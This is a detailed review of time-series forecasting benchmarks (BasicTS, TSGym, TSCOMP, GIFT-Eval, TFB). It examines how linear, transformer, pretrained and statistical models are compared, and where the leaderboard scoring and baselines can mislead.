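In 2023 Zeng and colleagues claimed that transformers are ineffective for forecasting, because a single linear layer beat them on the usual long-horizon datasets. Later papers introduced transformers that beat the linear models. Shao and colleagues suspected that the answer depends on the data. They compared three transformers and three linear models from the original dispute on two traffic datasets and two from the ETT collection (electricity transformers), always with a horizon of 336 steps. These are the MAEs in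 original units:

| Model | PEMS04 | PEMS08 | ETTh2 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer | 27.94 | 26.92 | 7.12 | 5.84 |
| Autoformer | 34.72 | 33.75 | 3.33 | 2.74 |
| FEDformer | **26.89** | **25.14** | 3.27 | 2.70 |
| Linear | 37.42 | 34.04 | 3.18 | 2.52 |
| DLinear | 37.51 | 34.15 | **3.13** | **2.49** |
| NLinear | 37.62 | 34.11 | 3.16 | **2.49** |

The linear models outperform FEDformer on the kind of data most papers had tested them on, but do much worse than it on traffic data. DLinear's error is 4% below FEDformer's on ETTh2, but on the traffic dataset PEMS04, FEDformer's error is 28% below that of the best linear model.

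Shao and colleagues attribute this to how regular the data are. Traffic repeats almost the same pattern every day, and a large network can learn that pattern in detail. The linear model is too simple to do this, so it underfits. On PEMS04 it has 0.11 million parameters, while FEDformer has about 18 million. In the ETT data the level drifts and the cycles vary, so a large network overfits by learning details of the training period that don't recur later.

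The paper's training curves fit this account. On PEMS08, FEDformer's training, validation and test errors all keep falling, while DLinear's errors stay flat from the start, even on the training data. On ETTh2, FEDformer's training error keeps falling, but its validation and test errors are already rising after two passes through the data.

The same results led Shao and colleagues to warn of an "illusion of progress". Researchers had developed long-horizon models mostly on datasets such as ETT and Exchange, so a better score there might not carry over to data with clearer patterns. The best example is Autoformer, which came out after Informer and has less than half its error on ETTh2, but 24% higher error on PEMS04.

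The BasicTS paper goes further and claims that many recent models struggle to beat Informer on regular data. Its PEMS08 results hardly support this. PatchTST has an error of 19.86 and Triformer 18.74, against Informer's 26.92, and Crossformer and Pyraformer also clearly beat Informer. There was real progress on traffic data too. Some table entries also need care. Informer's root mean squared error on ETTh2 is listed as 6.87, below its mean absolute error of 7.12, which is mathematically impossible.

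### How far do a few datasets support the explanation?

From these results, Shao and colleagues hypothesize that advanced networks do better on data with clear and stable patterns, and that basic ones generally do better on data with drift or without clear patterns. They sorted the datasets by looking at plots, because they know of no accepted measure of how predictable a series is. For three datasets (PEMS03, ETTh2 and Exchange), they also cut the series into windows, used t-SNE to place similar windows close together on a two-dimensional map, and compared the maps for the training and test periods. The two periods overlap well for PEMS03 but not for the other two datasets.

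The datasets are not quite comparable here, because a PEMS03 window covers two hours, an ETTh2 window 28 days and an Exchange window 672 days, although Shao and colleagues report similar maps with other window lengths. The datasets also differ in total length. PEMS04 and PEMS08 cover two months each, ETT 20 months and Exchange 27 years. Traffic patterns have little time to drift in two months, so the traffic datasets may look stable partly because they are short.

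The four datasets in the main experiment also provide fewer than four independent cases. ETTh2 and ETTm2 are hourly and 15-minute readings from the same electricity transformer, and PEMS04 and PEMS08 are both traffic counts. In effect the experiment compares two kinds of data, which differ in much more than stability. PEMS04 has about 5.2 million readings and ETTh2 about 100,000, so FEDformer may overfit on ETTh2 simply because the dataset is too small.

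The look-back window could also matter. Even 720 steps of traffic data cover only two and a half days, so a linear model that ignores the calendar can't predict on a Friday that Saturday will be different, while FEDformer can because it uses the calendar. But calendar information isn't the full explanation, because PatchTST doesn't use it either and still beats the linear models on PEMS08 by a wide margin.

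PatchTST is also the biggest problem for the hypothesis. Shao and colleagues left it out of the main experiment, but elsewhere they report its MAE on ETTh2 as 2.97, lower than DLinear's 3.13. So a transformer beats the linear models on data that should favour them. Shao and colleagues partly allow for this by counting PatchTST among the models with few built-in assumptions, which they expect to do well on data without clear patterns. But that classifies models by the strength of their assumptions, rather than by whether their networks are advanced or basic.

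Electricity has a strong daily cycle and more readings than PEMS04, yet DLinear (with an error of 250) beats FEDformer (317) and slightly beats PatchTST (254). Neither regular patterns nor the amount of data predicts that result. A few very large customers probably dominate these errors, however. The experiment clearly shows that a ranking from one group of datasets can reverse on another, but it provides much weaker evidence for why.

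### When do the other series help?

Traffic papers usually connect sensors in a graph, while long-horizon papers often ignore relationships between variables. Shao and colleagues tried to measure when such relationships matter. Suppose two sensors show the same rise in traffic at seven in the morning, but an hour later only one of the roads is jammed. A network that applies the same function to each sensor's past has to give both the same forecast, so at least one will be wrong. Shao and colleagues call this problem spatial indistinguishability.

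They compare every pair of series at every time step with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two stretches have the same shape, whatever their size. Two pasts count as similar above 0.9, and two futures count as different below 0.5. This gives two ratios:

$$r_1 = \frac{\text{pairs with similar pasts and different futures}}{\text{all pairs}} \qquad r_2 = \frac{\text{pairs with similar pasts and different futures}}{\text{pairs with similar pasts}}$$

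With 100 sensors there are 10,000 pairs at each time step, counting both orders and each sensor paired with itself. If 4,000 of them have similar pasts and 400 of those then diverge, $r_1$ is 4% and $r_2$ is 10%. $r_1$ is the share of all pairs that have similar pasts but different futures, and $r_2$ is the share of pairs with similar pasts whose futures differ. Both are very low for ETT, Electricity, Exchange and Weather, and much higher for the traffic datasets METR-LA, PEMS-BAY, PEMS04 and PEMS08.

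Cosine similarity ignores size, which is a weakness of the measure. A quiet road and a motorway with the same daily traffic pattern can count as indistinguishable, even though a neural network could easily tell them apart by volume.

To test whether the ratios are useful, Shao and colleagues removed the part of two models that deals with other series. STID lost its learned label for each series. AGCRN, which learns a graph of connections, kept only each series' connection to itself. The MAEs were:

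| Dataset | STID | STID without labels | AGCRN | AGCRN without graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 3.12 | 3.58 | 3.16 | 3.36 |
| PEMS-BAY | 1.56 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| Exchange | 0.0325 | 0.0312 | 0.0455 | 0.0421 |
| ETTm1 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 2.29 | 1.89 |

Removing the part raises the error on the two traffic datasets by about 15% for STID and 6% for AGCRN. On Exchange and ETTm1, removing it lowers the error by as much as 17%. On each of the four datasets, the effect has the same direction in both models, which are quite different, and this makes the result better controlled than the comparison of whole models.

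The choice of datasets again weakens the result. The traffic datasets have 207 and 325 series and the others have 8 and 7, so the results would look the same if these components were only worthwhile with many series. Electricity has 321 series but low ratios, so it could have helped show whether the ratios or the number of series explains the results. Shao and colleagues computed its ratios but didn't include it in this test.

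### Varying the parts instead of whole models

The STID and AGCRN test changes only one part, whereas most models in a benchmark's collection differ in several. If PatchTST beats Informer, the reason could be its attention mechanism, its grouping of time steps into patches, its separate treatment of each variable or its normalisation. Researchers at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics have built two benchmarks that split such models into components and recombine them.

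In *TSGym*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) defined 16 design choices, including normalisation, type of network, look-back window and learning rate, and tested models built from random combinations of them on ten datasets. They then compared the better results for each option. Normalising each input window helped on almost every dataset. Splitting a series into trend and season helped on ETTm1 but hurt on several others. Processing each variable separately was better except on Traffic and ILI (weekly illness counts). Transformers beat simple feed-forward networks only on Traffic, ILI and Weather. Traffic fits Shao and colleagues' hypothesis about regular patterns, but ILI and Weather aren't obvious examples.

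Random sampling may miss some combinations. In *Beyond Holistic Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) based their second benchmark, TSCOMP, on 11 design choices with 49 options in total, enough for more than a million models. They first excluded combinations that can't work. Then they repeatedly added the model that covered the most untested pairs of options, until nearly every valid pair was covered. This took about 136 models per horizon and more than 20,000 evaluations across 13 datasets.

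They then calculated how much of the explained variation in error came from each choice:

| Design choice | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | 63.0% |
| Separate or joint processing of variables | 11.1% |
| How the series is cut up for the network | 7.1% |
| Training loss | 5.4% |
| All choices about network architecture together | 8.0% |

This result is striking in a field that mostly publishes new architectures, and it agrees with Padilha and colleagues' finding that preprocessing can matter more than the model. But one of the options was no normalisation at all, which did very badly. Compared with it, the two best methods, RevIN and stationary normalisation, lower the standardised MSE by 1.18 and 1.16, so the choice between them hardly matters. Many recent models already include one of the two. Most of the 63% therefore comes from leaving out a step that researchers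 now routinely include. Architecture would account for a larger share among models that all normalise.

TSCOMP also gives some independent support to the idea that whether other series help depends on the dataset. Processing variables separately is better on average, but its standardised MSE is 0.22 higher on the three datasets with the strongest correlations between variables than on the three with the weakest. The effect is modest and again rests on only six datasets.

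Both benchmarks come with a small network that predicts from a dataset's characteristics which combination of parts will work best. The 2025 version had the lowest MSE on six of nine long-horizon datasets, but that lead depends heavily on which scores are used for the rival models. DUET, for example, has an MSE of 0.797 on Traffic in the 2025 paper and 0.396 in the 2026 paper. In 2025 the rivals used a look-back window of 96 steps on this dataset, while TSGym's search included windows of up to 512, so a longer window probably explains much of DUET's improvement. TSGym beats DUET on all seven datasets that appear in both papers when the 2025 figures are used, but against DUET's 2026 figures it wins on two, ties on one and loses on four.

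The 2026 version used only feed-forward networks and was best on 10 of 14 long-horizon measures. But its results came from combining the forecasts of its five top-ranked models, while each competitor was a single model. Averaging several models usually lowers the error, so part of this lead may come from averaging rather than from choosing better parts.

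## How does GIFT-Eval score trained and pretrained models in one table?

BasicTS mainly compares networks trained separately on each dataset. That design doesn't suit pretrained models well, because their developers want to show that one set of weights can forecast data from many fields without further training. Researchers at Salesforce released GIFT-Eval in 2024 to test pretrained models alongside older approaches.

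### Counting the test data

Aksu and colleagues collected 144,246 test series from seven domains: economics and finance, energy, healthcare, nature, sales, transport, and web and cloud operations (for example, the load on servers in a data centre). The ten sampling frequencies range from one value every ten seconds to one a year. Published descriptions disagree about the number of datasets, but they count the same data in different ways:

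| Count | What it treats as one unit |
|---|---|
| 23 datasets | each source dataset, with the whole M4 competition as one |
| 28 datasets | the same, but with M4's yearly, quarterly, monthly, weekly, daily and hourly series as six |
| 55 datasets | each dataset at each sampling frequency |
| 97 tasks | each of those 55 at each forecast horizon |

The full GIFT-Eval paper lists 23 datasets. An earlier workshop version by Aksu and colleagues lists 28, as does Salesforce's web page for the benchmark. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) gives 55. The number of data points also depends on how they are counted. The series contain about 158 million time steps, or 177 million values if each variable of a multivariate series counts separately.

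All 55 combinations have a short-horizon task. Only 21 of them, all with hourly or more frequent data, also have medium and long tasks, with horizons ten and fifteen times as long as the short one. The paper on the foundation model Zeus likewise lists 55 short, 21 medium and 21 long tasks.

Each task has the same weight in the overall score, however many series it contains. The M4 data make up 69% of all series but only 6 of the 97 tasks. Energy has 32 tasks and sales has four, so being good at energy data improves a model's overall score much more than being good at sales data. The energy tasks come from four datasets: two electricity transformers, a set of solar plants and the consumption of 370 electricity customers.

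### The pretraining corpus

Aksu and colleagues provide 230 billion data points for pretraining, mostly from LOTSA, a large open collection that Salesforce researchers had assembled for Moirai. Aksu and colleagues set some of LOTSA's datasets aside for the test and kept the rest for pretraining, so the two parts don't overlap. They count 88 pretraining datasets, though others count 89 or 132.

The corpus is less varied than its size suggests. Two collections of climate data, ERA5 and CMIP6, account for about 87% of the values if every variable counts separately. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) describe a family of foundation models from The Forecasting Company. They left out both collections when they trained the first model because the two were so large and uniform. That left about 25 billion real values, to which they added a larger amount of synthetic data.

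A shared corpus could make pretrained models easier to compare, as BasicTS does for trained models. If two teams pretrained different networks on only this corpus, neither network would have seen the test series, and any difference in score would come from the networks and how the teams trained them. Because the original Moirai had trained on some of the test data, Aksu and colleagues pretrained new versions from scratch on the corpus. But GIFT-Eval doesn't require anyone to use the corpus, and developers usually add their own data or change the mixture, as Meyer and colleagues did. Comparing two pretrained models on the leaderboard therefore also means comparing their training data.

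### One dataset from file to score

One of the test datasets is the hourly ETT1 data, called ETTh1 in the long-horizon tests. It has seven variables and 17,420 time steps. GIFT-Eval's code loads and splits the data with a shared Dataset class, which Aksu and colleagues strongly recommend to anyone submitting results. For models that forecast only one variable at a time, the code flattens the data into seven separate series.

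The split reserves roughly the last 10% of the series, here 1,742 hours, for testing. The code covers this stretch with non-overlapping windows, each as long as the horizon. The published window counts are consistent with using as many windows as it takes to cover the 10%, up to a maximum of 20.

| ETT1 task | Horizon | Test windows | Hours tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 48 hours | 20 | 960 |
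| Medium | 480 hours | 4 | 1,920 |
| Long | 720 hours | 3 | 2,160 |

Because of the rounding and the limit of 20, the three tasks test different periods. The short task covers only the last 40 days, while the long one covers the last 90. The long task has only three windows for each of seven variables, or 21 forecasts in all, while the usual long-horizon test on this dataset has more than 2,000 overlapping windows per variable.

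The next step depends on the kind of model. In the 2024 experiments, Aksu and colleagues fitted statistical models to each series after shortening it to at most 1,000 values. If a model took more than a day on a dataset, they used the seasonal naive forecast instead.

GIFT-Eval trained the deep models separately for each of the 97 tasks, so the 48-hour and 720-hour forecasts of ETT1 came from different networks. For each model and task, it tried 15 combinations of settings and used the last window before the test period as validation data.

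A foundation model skips these steps and receives only the values before each test window as context. These contexts have grown longer. In 2024, Aksu and colleagues gave TimesFM at most 512 values, about three weeks of hourly data, while the t0 models take up to 8,192, almost a year.

All models should deliver nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, for each future hour. The median determines the MASE, and all nine determine the CRPS. Some models predict fewer quantiles (t0 predicts five), so their developers interpolate the rest. Developers may also submit only a point forecast, but this can worsen a model's CRPS considerably. *KALEIDO* (2026), a paper on using a vision model for forecasting, reports almost the same relative MASE for two foundation models: 0.899 for VisionTS, from the paper's own rerun, and 0.901 for Moirai-base, from the benchmark's published results. But VisionTS gives only a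 point forecast, and its relative CRPS is much worse (0.786, against 0.610 for Moirai-base).

The last step for each task is to divide the model's MASE and CRPS by those of seasonal naive, which gives its relative scores.

### From 97 scores to one position

GIFT-Eval combines the 97 relative scores with a geometric mean. If $e_i$ is the model's error on task $i$ and $b_i$ is that of seasonal naive, the overall score is

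$$S = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{97} \frac{e_i}{b_i}\right)^{1/97} = \frac{\left(\prod_i e_i\right)^{1/97}}{\left(\prod_i b_i\right)^{1/97}}$$

With a geometric mean, halving the baseline's error on one task exactly offsets doubling it on another. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which would make the model look worse than the baseline. The choice of baseline also doesn't affect the order of the models, because the denominator on the right-hand side of the formula is the same for every model. A different baseline would multiply all the scores by the same factor.

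The leaderboard also gives each entry an average rank and sorts by it. It ranks all entries by error on each task, then averages each entry's ranks across the 97 tasks. Ranks ignore the size of the differences in error. Suppose there are only two models, and A's error is 1% lower than B's on 60 tasks, while B's is 30% lower than A's on the other 37. A has the better average rank (1.38 against 1.62), but B has a much better geometric mean.

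The two methods also disagree on the real leaderboard. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026) reports an entry that placed 43rd by average rank on MASE but 7th by geometric mean. A model's average rank also depends on which other models have entered, so it can change even if the model's forecasts stay the same.

Several parts of this procedure have changed since the original paper of October 2024, which measured point forecasts with MAPE. Crossformer's relative MAPE on the energy data was about nine billion, possibly because solar output falls to zero at night. MASE had replaced MAPE by 5 August 2025. On that day, according to Sikder and Pillutla, the leaderboard stopped sorting by average rank on CRPS, and it now sorts by average rank on MASE.

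The averaging method also seems to have changed. The figures in the 2024 paper are consistent with an arithmetic mean, which a single failure can dominate. AutoETS, an automatic version of exponential smoothing, has an average relative CRPS of 6.57 × 10²³ on the long tasks, presumably because its forecasts on one of them diverged. Under a geometric mean over 97 tasks, a single relative score of 10²⁵ would multiply the overall result by only about 1.8. The 2024 paper's scores are therefore not on the same scale as the 2026 scores.

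### The results of 2024

Aksu and colleagues tested 17 methods: five statistical models, eight trained deep models and four foundation models, some of them in several sizes. PatchTST came first overall with a relative CRPS of 0.563, ahead of the largest Moirai with 0.593. The result depended strongly on the horizon. These are the relative CRPS values of some of the leading models and of ARIMA:

| Model | Kind | Short | Medium | Long |
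|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Large | foundation | **0.586** | 0.751 | 0.621 |
| Moirai-Large | foundation | 0.602 | 0.625 | 0.539 |
| TimesFM | foundation | 0.645 | 0.814 | 0.654 |
| PatchTST | trained | 0.628 | **0.519** | **0.437** |
| TFT | trained | 0.676 | 0.529 | 0.453 |
| iTransformer | trained | 0.728 | 0.529 | 0.455 |
| ARIMA | statistical | 0.778 | 0.863 | 0.843 |

On the short tasks, the best foundation model was 7% ahead of PatchTST. On the long tasks, PatchTST's error was 19% below Moirai-Large's and 30% below Chronos-Large's.

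Aksu and colleagues attribute the weakness of Chronos and TimesFM to how they produce long forecasts. TimesFM forecasts 128 steps at a time, so it needs six rounds to reach 720 steps. Each round after the first takes the earlier forecasts as input, including any errors in them. PatchTST, by contrast, produces the whole horizon at once.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison mixes horizon with sampling frequency. The medium and long tasks contain only hourly or more frequent data, whereas the short tasks also include daily to yearly series. Aksu and colleagues found that foundation models did best on daily and slower data, while trained models generally did better on data recorded by the minute or hour. So even if the horizon made no difference, the foundation models would have looked better on the short tasks. Comparing the three horizons on only the 21 combinations that have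 all of them would separate the two effects.

Results also varied by domain. On web and cloud data, PatchTST (0.518) and iTransformer (0.522) did much better than Moirai-Large (0.742), Chronos-Large (0.791) and TimesFM (0.976), and TimesFM barely beat seasonal naive. Aksu and colleagues note that the variance of these series changes a lot over time, and they suspect that the pretraining data contained too few series like them. In economics and finance, TimesFM (0.729) and Moirai-Large (0.736) beat PatchTST (0.815).

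Statistical models did well in a few cases. In healthcare, ARIMA (0.631) beat PatchTST (0.679) but not Chronos-Large (0.531), and the Theta method was the best of all models on data recorded every ten seconds. But healthcare has only five tasks, and the ten-second data has only six, from two related datasets, so these results are weak evidence about statistical models in general.

An average also doesn't show how much a model's results vary between tasks. Crossformer came first on 16 of the 97 tasks, more than any other model, but was one of the worst on the short tasks. PatchTST came first on only 10 but was rarely far behind.

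### The leaderboard in late 2026

The leaderboard had 27 submissions, 14 of them foundation models, when Salesforce published *Introducing Moirai 2.0*. Sikder and Pillutla counted 128 displayed entries on 7 September 2026 and 170 on 13 November.

GIFT-Eval stores each entry as a results file and a short description file. In the description, submitters declare whether the model has seen test data (leakage) and whether others can get the code to reproduce the results. The reliability of these declarations depends on the submitters. In September, submitters declared leakage for 17 entries and no reproduction code for 55 of the 130 registered entries.

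Apart from statistical and trained deep models, the entries now include several kinds of system:

- **Pretrained models** make zero-shot forecasts, provided that their pretraining data contained none of the test series.
- **Fine-tuned models** start from pretrained weights and continue training on GIFT-Eval's own training data.
- **Ensembles and routers** combine the forecasts of several models or choose between them. *TW3Cast* (2026), for example, uses a fixed rule to choose among lightly fine-tuned foundation models, and its developers selected everything on the training data.
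- **Agentic systems** is the label for pipelines that select or combine several forecasters for each series, so they overlap with ensembles and routers.

Statistical and trained deep models remain on the leaderboard but no longer compete for the top places. All ten leading entries on 7 September were agentic, with STRIDE w/ Synapse, EXAONE-Forecast-Agent and LS-MoE in the first three places. None of the ten declared leakage, but nine had no reproduction code. Even these systems are far from winning on every task. Based on the gaps that Sikder and Pillutla report, the leader's average rank was about 15, and the entries in fifth to seventh place averaged about 22.

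An agentic system built on pretrained models usually scores at least slightly better than the models it contains, so its rank is of little use for judging which single model is best. Meyer and colleagues therefore compare only released pretrained models, as of September 2026. The table below gives some of their figures, along with older scores for PatchTST and Chronos-Large from *KALEIDO*. Each figure is the geometric mean of a model's relative scores over the 97 tasks.

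| Model | Kind | Parameters | CRPS | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | pretrained | 331 million | **0.456** | **0.667** |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | pretrained | 385 million | 0.467 | 0.685 |
| t0-beta | pretrained | 256 million | 0.474 | 0.687 |
| Toto 2.0 (largest) | pretrained | 2.45 billion | 0.476 | 0.696 |
| TiRex-2 | pretrained | 82.5 million | 0.478 | 0.697 |
| Chronos-2 | pretrained | 119 million | 0.485 | 0.698 |
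| Moirai 2.0 | pretrained | 11.4 million | 0.516 | 0.728 |
| PatchTST | trained | not listed | 0.587 | 0.849 |
| Chronos-Large | pretrained, with leakage | not listed | 0.647 | 0.870 |
| Seasonal naive | baseline | none | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, and *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) describes it as the first TimesFM designed for multivariate forecasting. TimesFM-3 leads the other pretrained models on both measures, but it wasn't in the top ten of the full leaderboard a week after its release. In November, Sikder and Pillutla found that Timestral, another new model, ranked 11th.

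PatchTST still beats Chronos-Large, as it did in 2024, but every newer pretrained model in the table beats PatchTST. TimesFM-3's CRPS is 22% lower than PatchTST's, and Moirai 2.0's is 12% lower with only 11.4 million parameters.

Model size doesn't explain much of the ranking among the newer models. TiRex-2, which uses a recurrent network instead of a transformer, has a thirtieth of the parameters of the largest Toto 2.0 and is less than half a percent behind it on CRPS. Differences this small may not mean much. Wen and colleagues matched Chronos-2 with a plain transformer.

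### Does the pattern by horizon survive?

The trained models of 2024 owed their lead to the medium and long tasks. They have very probably lost it there, at least on average. Suppose that TimesFM-3 and PatchTST were still level on the 42 medium and long tasks. TimesFM-3's whole advantage would then have to come from the 55 short ones, and to bring its overall CRPS 22% below PatchTST's, it would need a CRPS 36% lower on those:

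$$\left(\frac{0.4557}{0.587}\right)^{97/55} \approx 0.64$$

If PatchTST were still ahead on the longer tasks, the foundation model's lead on the short ones would have to be more than 36%. In 2024, the best foundation model led by only 7% on the short tasks. The lead could have grown that much without foundation models also overtaking PatchTST on the longer tasks, but this is unlikely.

Developers have also changed the design that Aksu and colleagues blamed for the poor long forecasts. The t0 models can forecast up to 1,024 steps in one pass, and GIFT-Eval's longest horizon is 900, so they never have to feed their own forecasts back in on this benchmark. They learn to make such long forecasts through contiguous patch masking, which hides whole stretches of a series during training and requires the model to forecast across the gap. TiRex introduced the technique, and Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3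 use it too.

Meyer and colleagues take their own results as a sign that forecasting in one pass keeps long forecasts more stable. Among 17 pretrained models, t0-alpha, the smaller of their two, ranks 12th on the short tasks, 9th on the medium ones and 6th on the long ones. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one from 2024. Compared with the five stronger models that they examined more closely, t0-alpha did worst on daily, weekly and monthly data, which appear only in the short tasks. Some of its rise from 12th to 6th may therefore come from the change in data rather than the longer horizon.

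The same calculation can't show how TimesFM-3 and PatchTST now compare on web and cloud data, where PatchTST's lead was largest, because these make up only 20 of the 97 tasks. If the two models scored equally on those 20, TimesFM-3 would need a CRPS about 27% lower than PatchTST's on the other 77 to reach its overall advantage of 22%, and those two figures aren't far apart. A network trained on a company's own server data could still match the best pretrained model on that data, and the overall score would hardly show it.

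## Are statistical, trained and pretrained models compared on equal terms?

Statistical, trained and pretrained models learn from different data, so even a shared pipeline can't prepare them all the same way. Benchmark designers have to decide how much tuning and history each kind of model gets, and these decisions affect the scores.

### How one set of rules can favour one kind of model

GIFT-Eval tried 15 combinations of settings for each trained deep model on each task, while an automatic procedure selected the settings for its ARIMA and ETS models. Foundation models aren't tuned on the task, but their developers may have compared many versions before releasing one. Wen and colleagues scored more than 20 versions of their plain transformer on GIFT-Eval's tasks. They took most of their default settings from earlier work, so these comparisons were mainly an experiment. But a developer who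 released the version that scored best out of 20 would have tuned on the test data, and the leaderboard could still list the model as zero-shot.

The models are also given different amounts of history. Abdelmalak and colleagues point out that most papers on trained networks compare them using a look-back window of 96 steps. GIFT-Eval gave its statistical models at most 1,000 values in 2024. Wen and colleagues list foundation-model contexts from 512 values for Moirai 2.0 to 16,384 for TimesFM-2.5. With five-minute data, 1,000 values cover three and a half days, while Chronos-2's 8,192 values cover four weeks. More history might not have helped ARIMA much, though, because it normally models only one seasonal cycle.

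Trained deep models can learn from the earlier part of the test dataset, while foundation models usually can't. Moirai 2.0 is an exception, since Wen and colleagues list the training part of GIFT-Eval among its pretraining data. Its GIFT-Eval forecasts are therefore not strictly zero-shot. It could learn from the same training data as PatchTST and from a large pretraining collection.

TFB follows the usual practice of refitting statistical models at every cut-off but does not refit neural networks. This can matter on long datasets such as Exchange, which covers 27 years. TFB uses the first 70% for training, so a network making the last forecasts was trained on data that ended about eight years earlier, while an ARIMA model has been refitted on the latest values.

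GIFT-Eval's one-day time limit worked against slow statistical methods, because the seasonal naive forecast that replaced theirs has a relative score of exactly 1. Suppose ARIMA would have scored 0.8 on ten of the 97 tasks but ran out of time on all of them. Its overall score would be 2.3% worse:

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.8}\right)^{10/97} \approx 1.023$$

The leading agentic entries on GIFT-Eval combine several forecasters, most of them pretrained. The benchmark's five statistical entries in 2024 were all single methods: naive, seasonal naive, and automatic versions of ARIMA, ETS and Theta.

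### Are the statistical baselines too weak?

Some forecasting researchers think that these comparisons disadvantage statistical models most. Bergmeir argued in *LLMs and Foundational Models* (2024) that foundation models were not yet as good as hoped, and in the 2024 talk *Fundamental limitations of foundational forecasting models* that inadequate evaluation was hiding their limits. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, calls Bergmeir's article the strongest independent critique of the field. As he summarises it, papers often implement the statistical baselines poorly, leave them out or select them narrowly. They also omit the averaging of several methods that made these baselines strong in earlier studies. Hyndman helped develop the standard automatic procedures for ARIMA and ETS, so he knows these methods well but also has a stake in them.

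The criticism that benchmarks lack statistical baselines applies to older benchmarks of multivariate forecasting, but no longer to the main frameworks. Qiu and colleagues reviewed the older benchmarks in 2024 and found that none had tested statistical methods. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench both run automatic ARIMA, automatic ETS and seasonal naive, and BasicTS now lists ARIMA and ETS among its models.

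There is some evidence of poor implementation. In the 2024 GIFT-Eval results, automatic ETS had an astronomically large average error on the long tasks, which no careful forecaster would have accepted. Researchers at Alexandria University found a less obvious failure while comparing TimesFM-3 with classical methods for *Foundation or Formula?*. On one set of artificial seasonal series, automatic ETS had a MASE of 2.41 in StatsForecast, a popular Python library, and 1.04 in the standard R implementation. The Python version had fitted a poor value for how quickly the seasonal pattern may change. Someone who ran only that version would have concluded that ETS is bad at such data.

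The Alexandria researchers also measured how much combining matters. They took 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition and forecast the official 18-month test period with foundation models, with single statistical methods, and with the plain average of ARIMA, ETS and Theta. They scored the forecasts that leading M4 entrants had published in 2018 in the same way:

| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| FFORMA (second in M4) | 0.889 |
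| Smyl's hybrid (winner of M4) | 0.907 |
| TiRex | 0.916 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.917 |
| Average of ARIMA, ETS and Theta | 0.929 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.939 |
| Automatic ETS | 0.966 |
| Theta | 1.006 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 |

TimesFM-3 is no more accurate than the simple average, and its error is 4.5% higher than that of FFORMA, which weights statistical forecasts according to the features of each series. FFORMA had an advantage too, because its developers trained the weighting on M4 data. If automatic ARIMA were the strongest baseline, TimesFM-3 would appear to be 1% better than statistical forecasting.

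So the objection matters when models score similarly on ordinary monthly series, but it probably doesn't explain the overall results on GIFT-Eval. On the short tasks in 2024, Moirai-Large's relative CRPS was 23% lower than ARIMA's, and newer foundation models are better still. Averaging three methods improved on ARIMA by only about 1% on the M4 sample. The gain could be larger on other kinds of data, but it would have to be many times larger to close that gap.

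### Statistical methods and neural networks in one pipeline

TFB was the first attempt to test all the older families of models on one multivariate benchmark. Qiu and colleagues included 22 methods: four statistical, three from conventional machine learning (linear regression, random forests and XGBoost) and 15 kinds of neural network. They ran 21 methods on 8,068 univariate series and 14 on 25 multivariate datasets.

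To show why the older methods belong in the comparison, they picked three datasets and forecast 24 steps ahead. Vector autoregression (VAR) is a statistical method that predicts each variable from the recent values of all the variables. These are the mean absolute errors:

| Dataset | VAR | Linear regression | PatchTST | NLinear | FEDformer | Crossformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ (share prices) | **0.462** | 0.616 | 0.567 | 0.522 | 0.547 | 0.745 |
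| Wind (wind power) | 0.620 | **0.583** | 0.652 | 0.640 | 0.697 | 0.590 |
| ILI (weekly illness counts) | 1.012 | 4.856 | **0.835** | 0.919 | 1.020 | 1.096 |

VAR's error on NASDAQ is 11% lower than the best neural network's. The original papers on FEDformer, Crossformer and PatchTST didn't compare those models with VAR or linear regression, so their readers couldn't have known this. But the results don't favour older methods in general. Linear regression beats Crossformer by only 1% on Wind, and on ILI its error is nearly six times PatchTST's.

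The NASDAQ result is also weaker than it looks. The dataset has 1,244 daily values for five variables, and the test covers only the last fifth, or about 250 days. Share prices are close to a random walk, so the natural baseline is the naive forecast. TFB includes no naive or seasonal naive forecast, so although VAR's lead shows that the networks did badly, we can't tell whether VAR would have beaten that baseline.

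Across all their datasets, Qiu and colleagues conclude that linear models do well on data with a rising trend or large shifts, and transformers do well on data with strong seasonality. Shao and colleagues had proposed broadly the same pattern from their BasicTS experiments on a few datasets.

### Which trained network should represent its kind?

A comparison with foundation models also needs strong trained networks, but there is no agreement on which ones are strong. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026) retrained eight networks on 14 datasets. The eight included the top models on the most popular long-horizon benchmark and others from the most active families of architecture. Tuning them took about 5,000 training runs, around 45 for each pair of model and dataset.

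Brigato and colleagues found that small changes to the set-up or the error measure were enough to overturn the impression that newly published models improve on older ones. They recommend that researchers publish how they searched for settings and test whether differences are statistically significant. A 2026 position paper, *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that comparisons of architectures overlook important design differences because researchers treat them as implementation details.

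This makes claims about "trained models" as a group less certain than they sound. PatchTST is the best-known trained model on GIFT-Eval, and today's foundation models clearly outperform it there. Another network, or PatchTST with three times the tuning, might narrow the gap, but developers of foundation models have little reason to test this.

### TimesFM-3 against statistical methods on generated data

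Foundation models may have been trained on public datasets such as M4, so tests on those datasets can't settle how they compare with statistical models. For their main experiment, the Alexandria researchers generated new series from nine formulas. Automatic ARIMA or ETS can represent five of the formulas exactly and a sixth in part. The other three produce a sudden jump in level, growth that gradually levels off, and intermittent demand, where about 70% of the values are zero. The researchers generated 200 series for each formula at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), which gave 36 scenarios and 7,200 series. Every method forecast the next 12 values.

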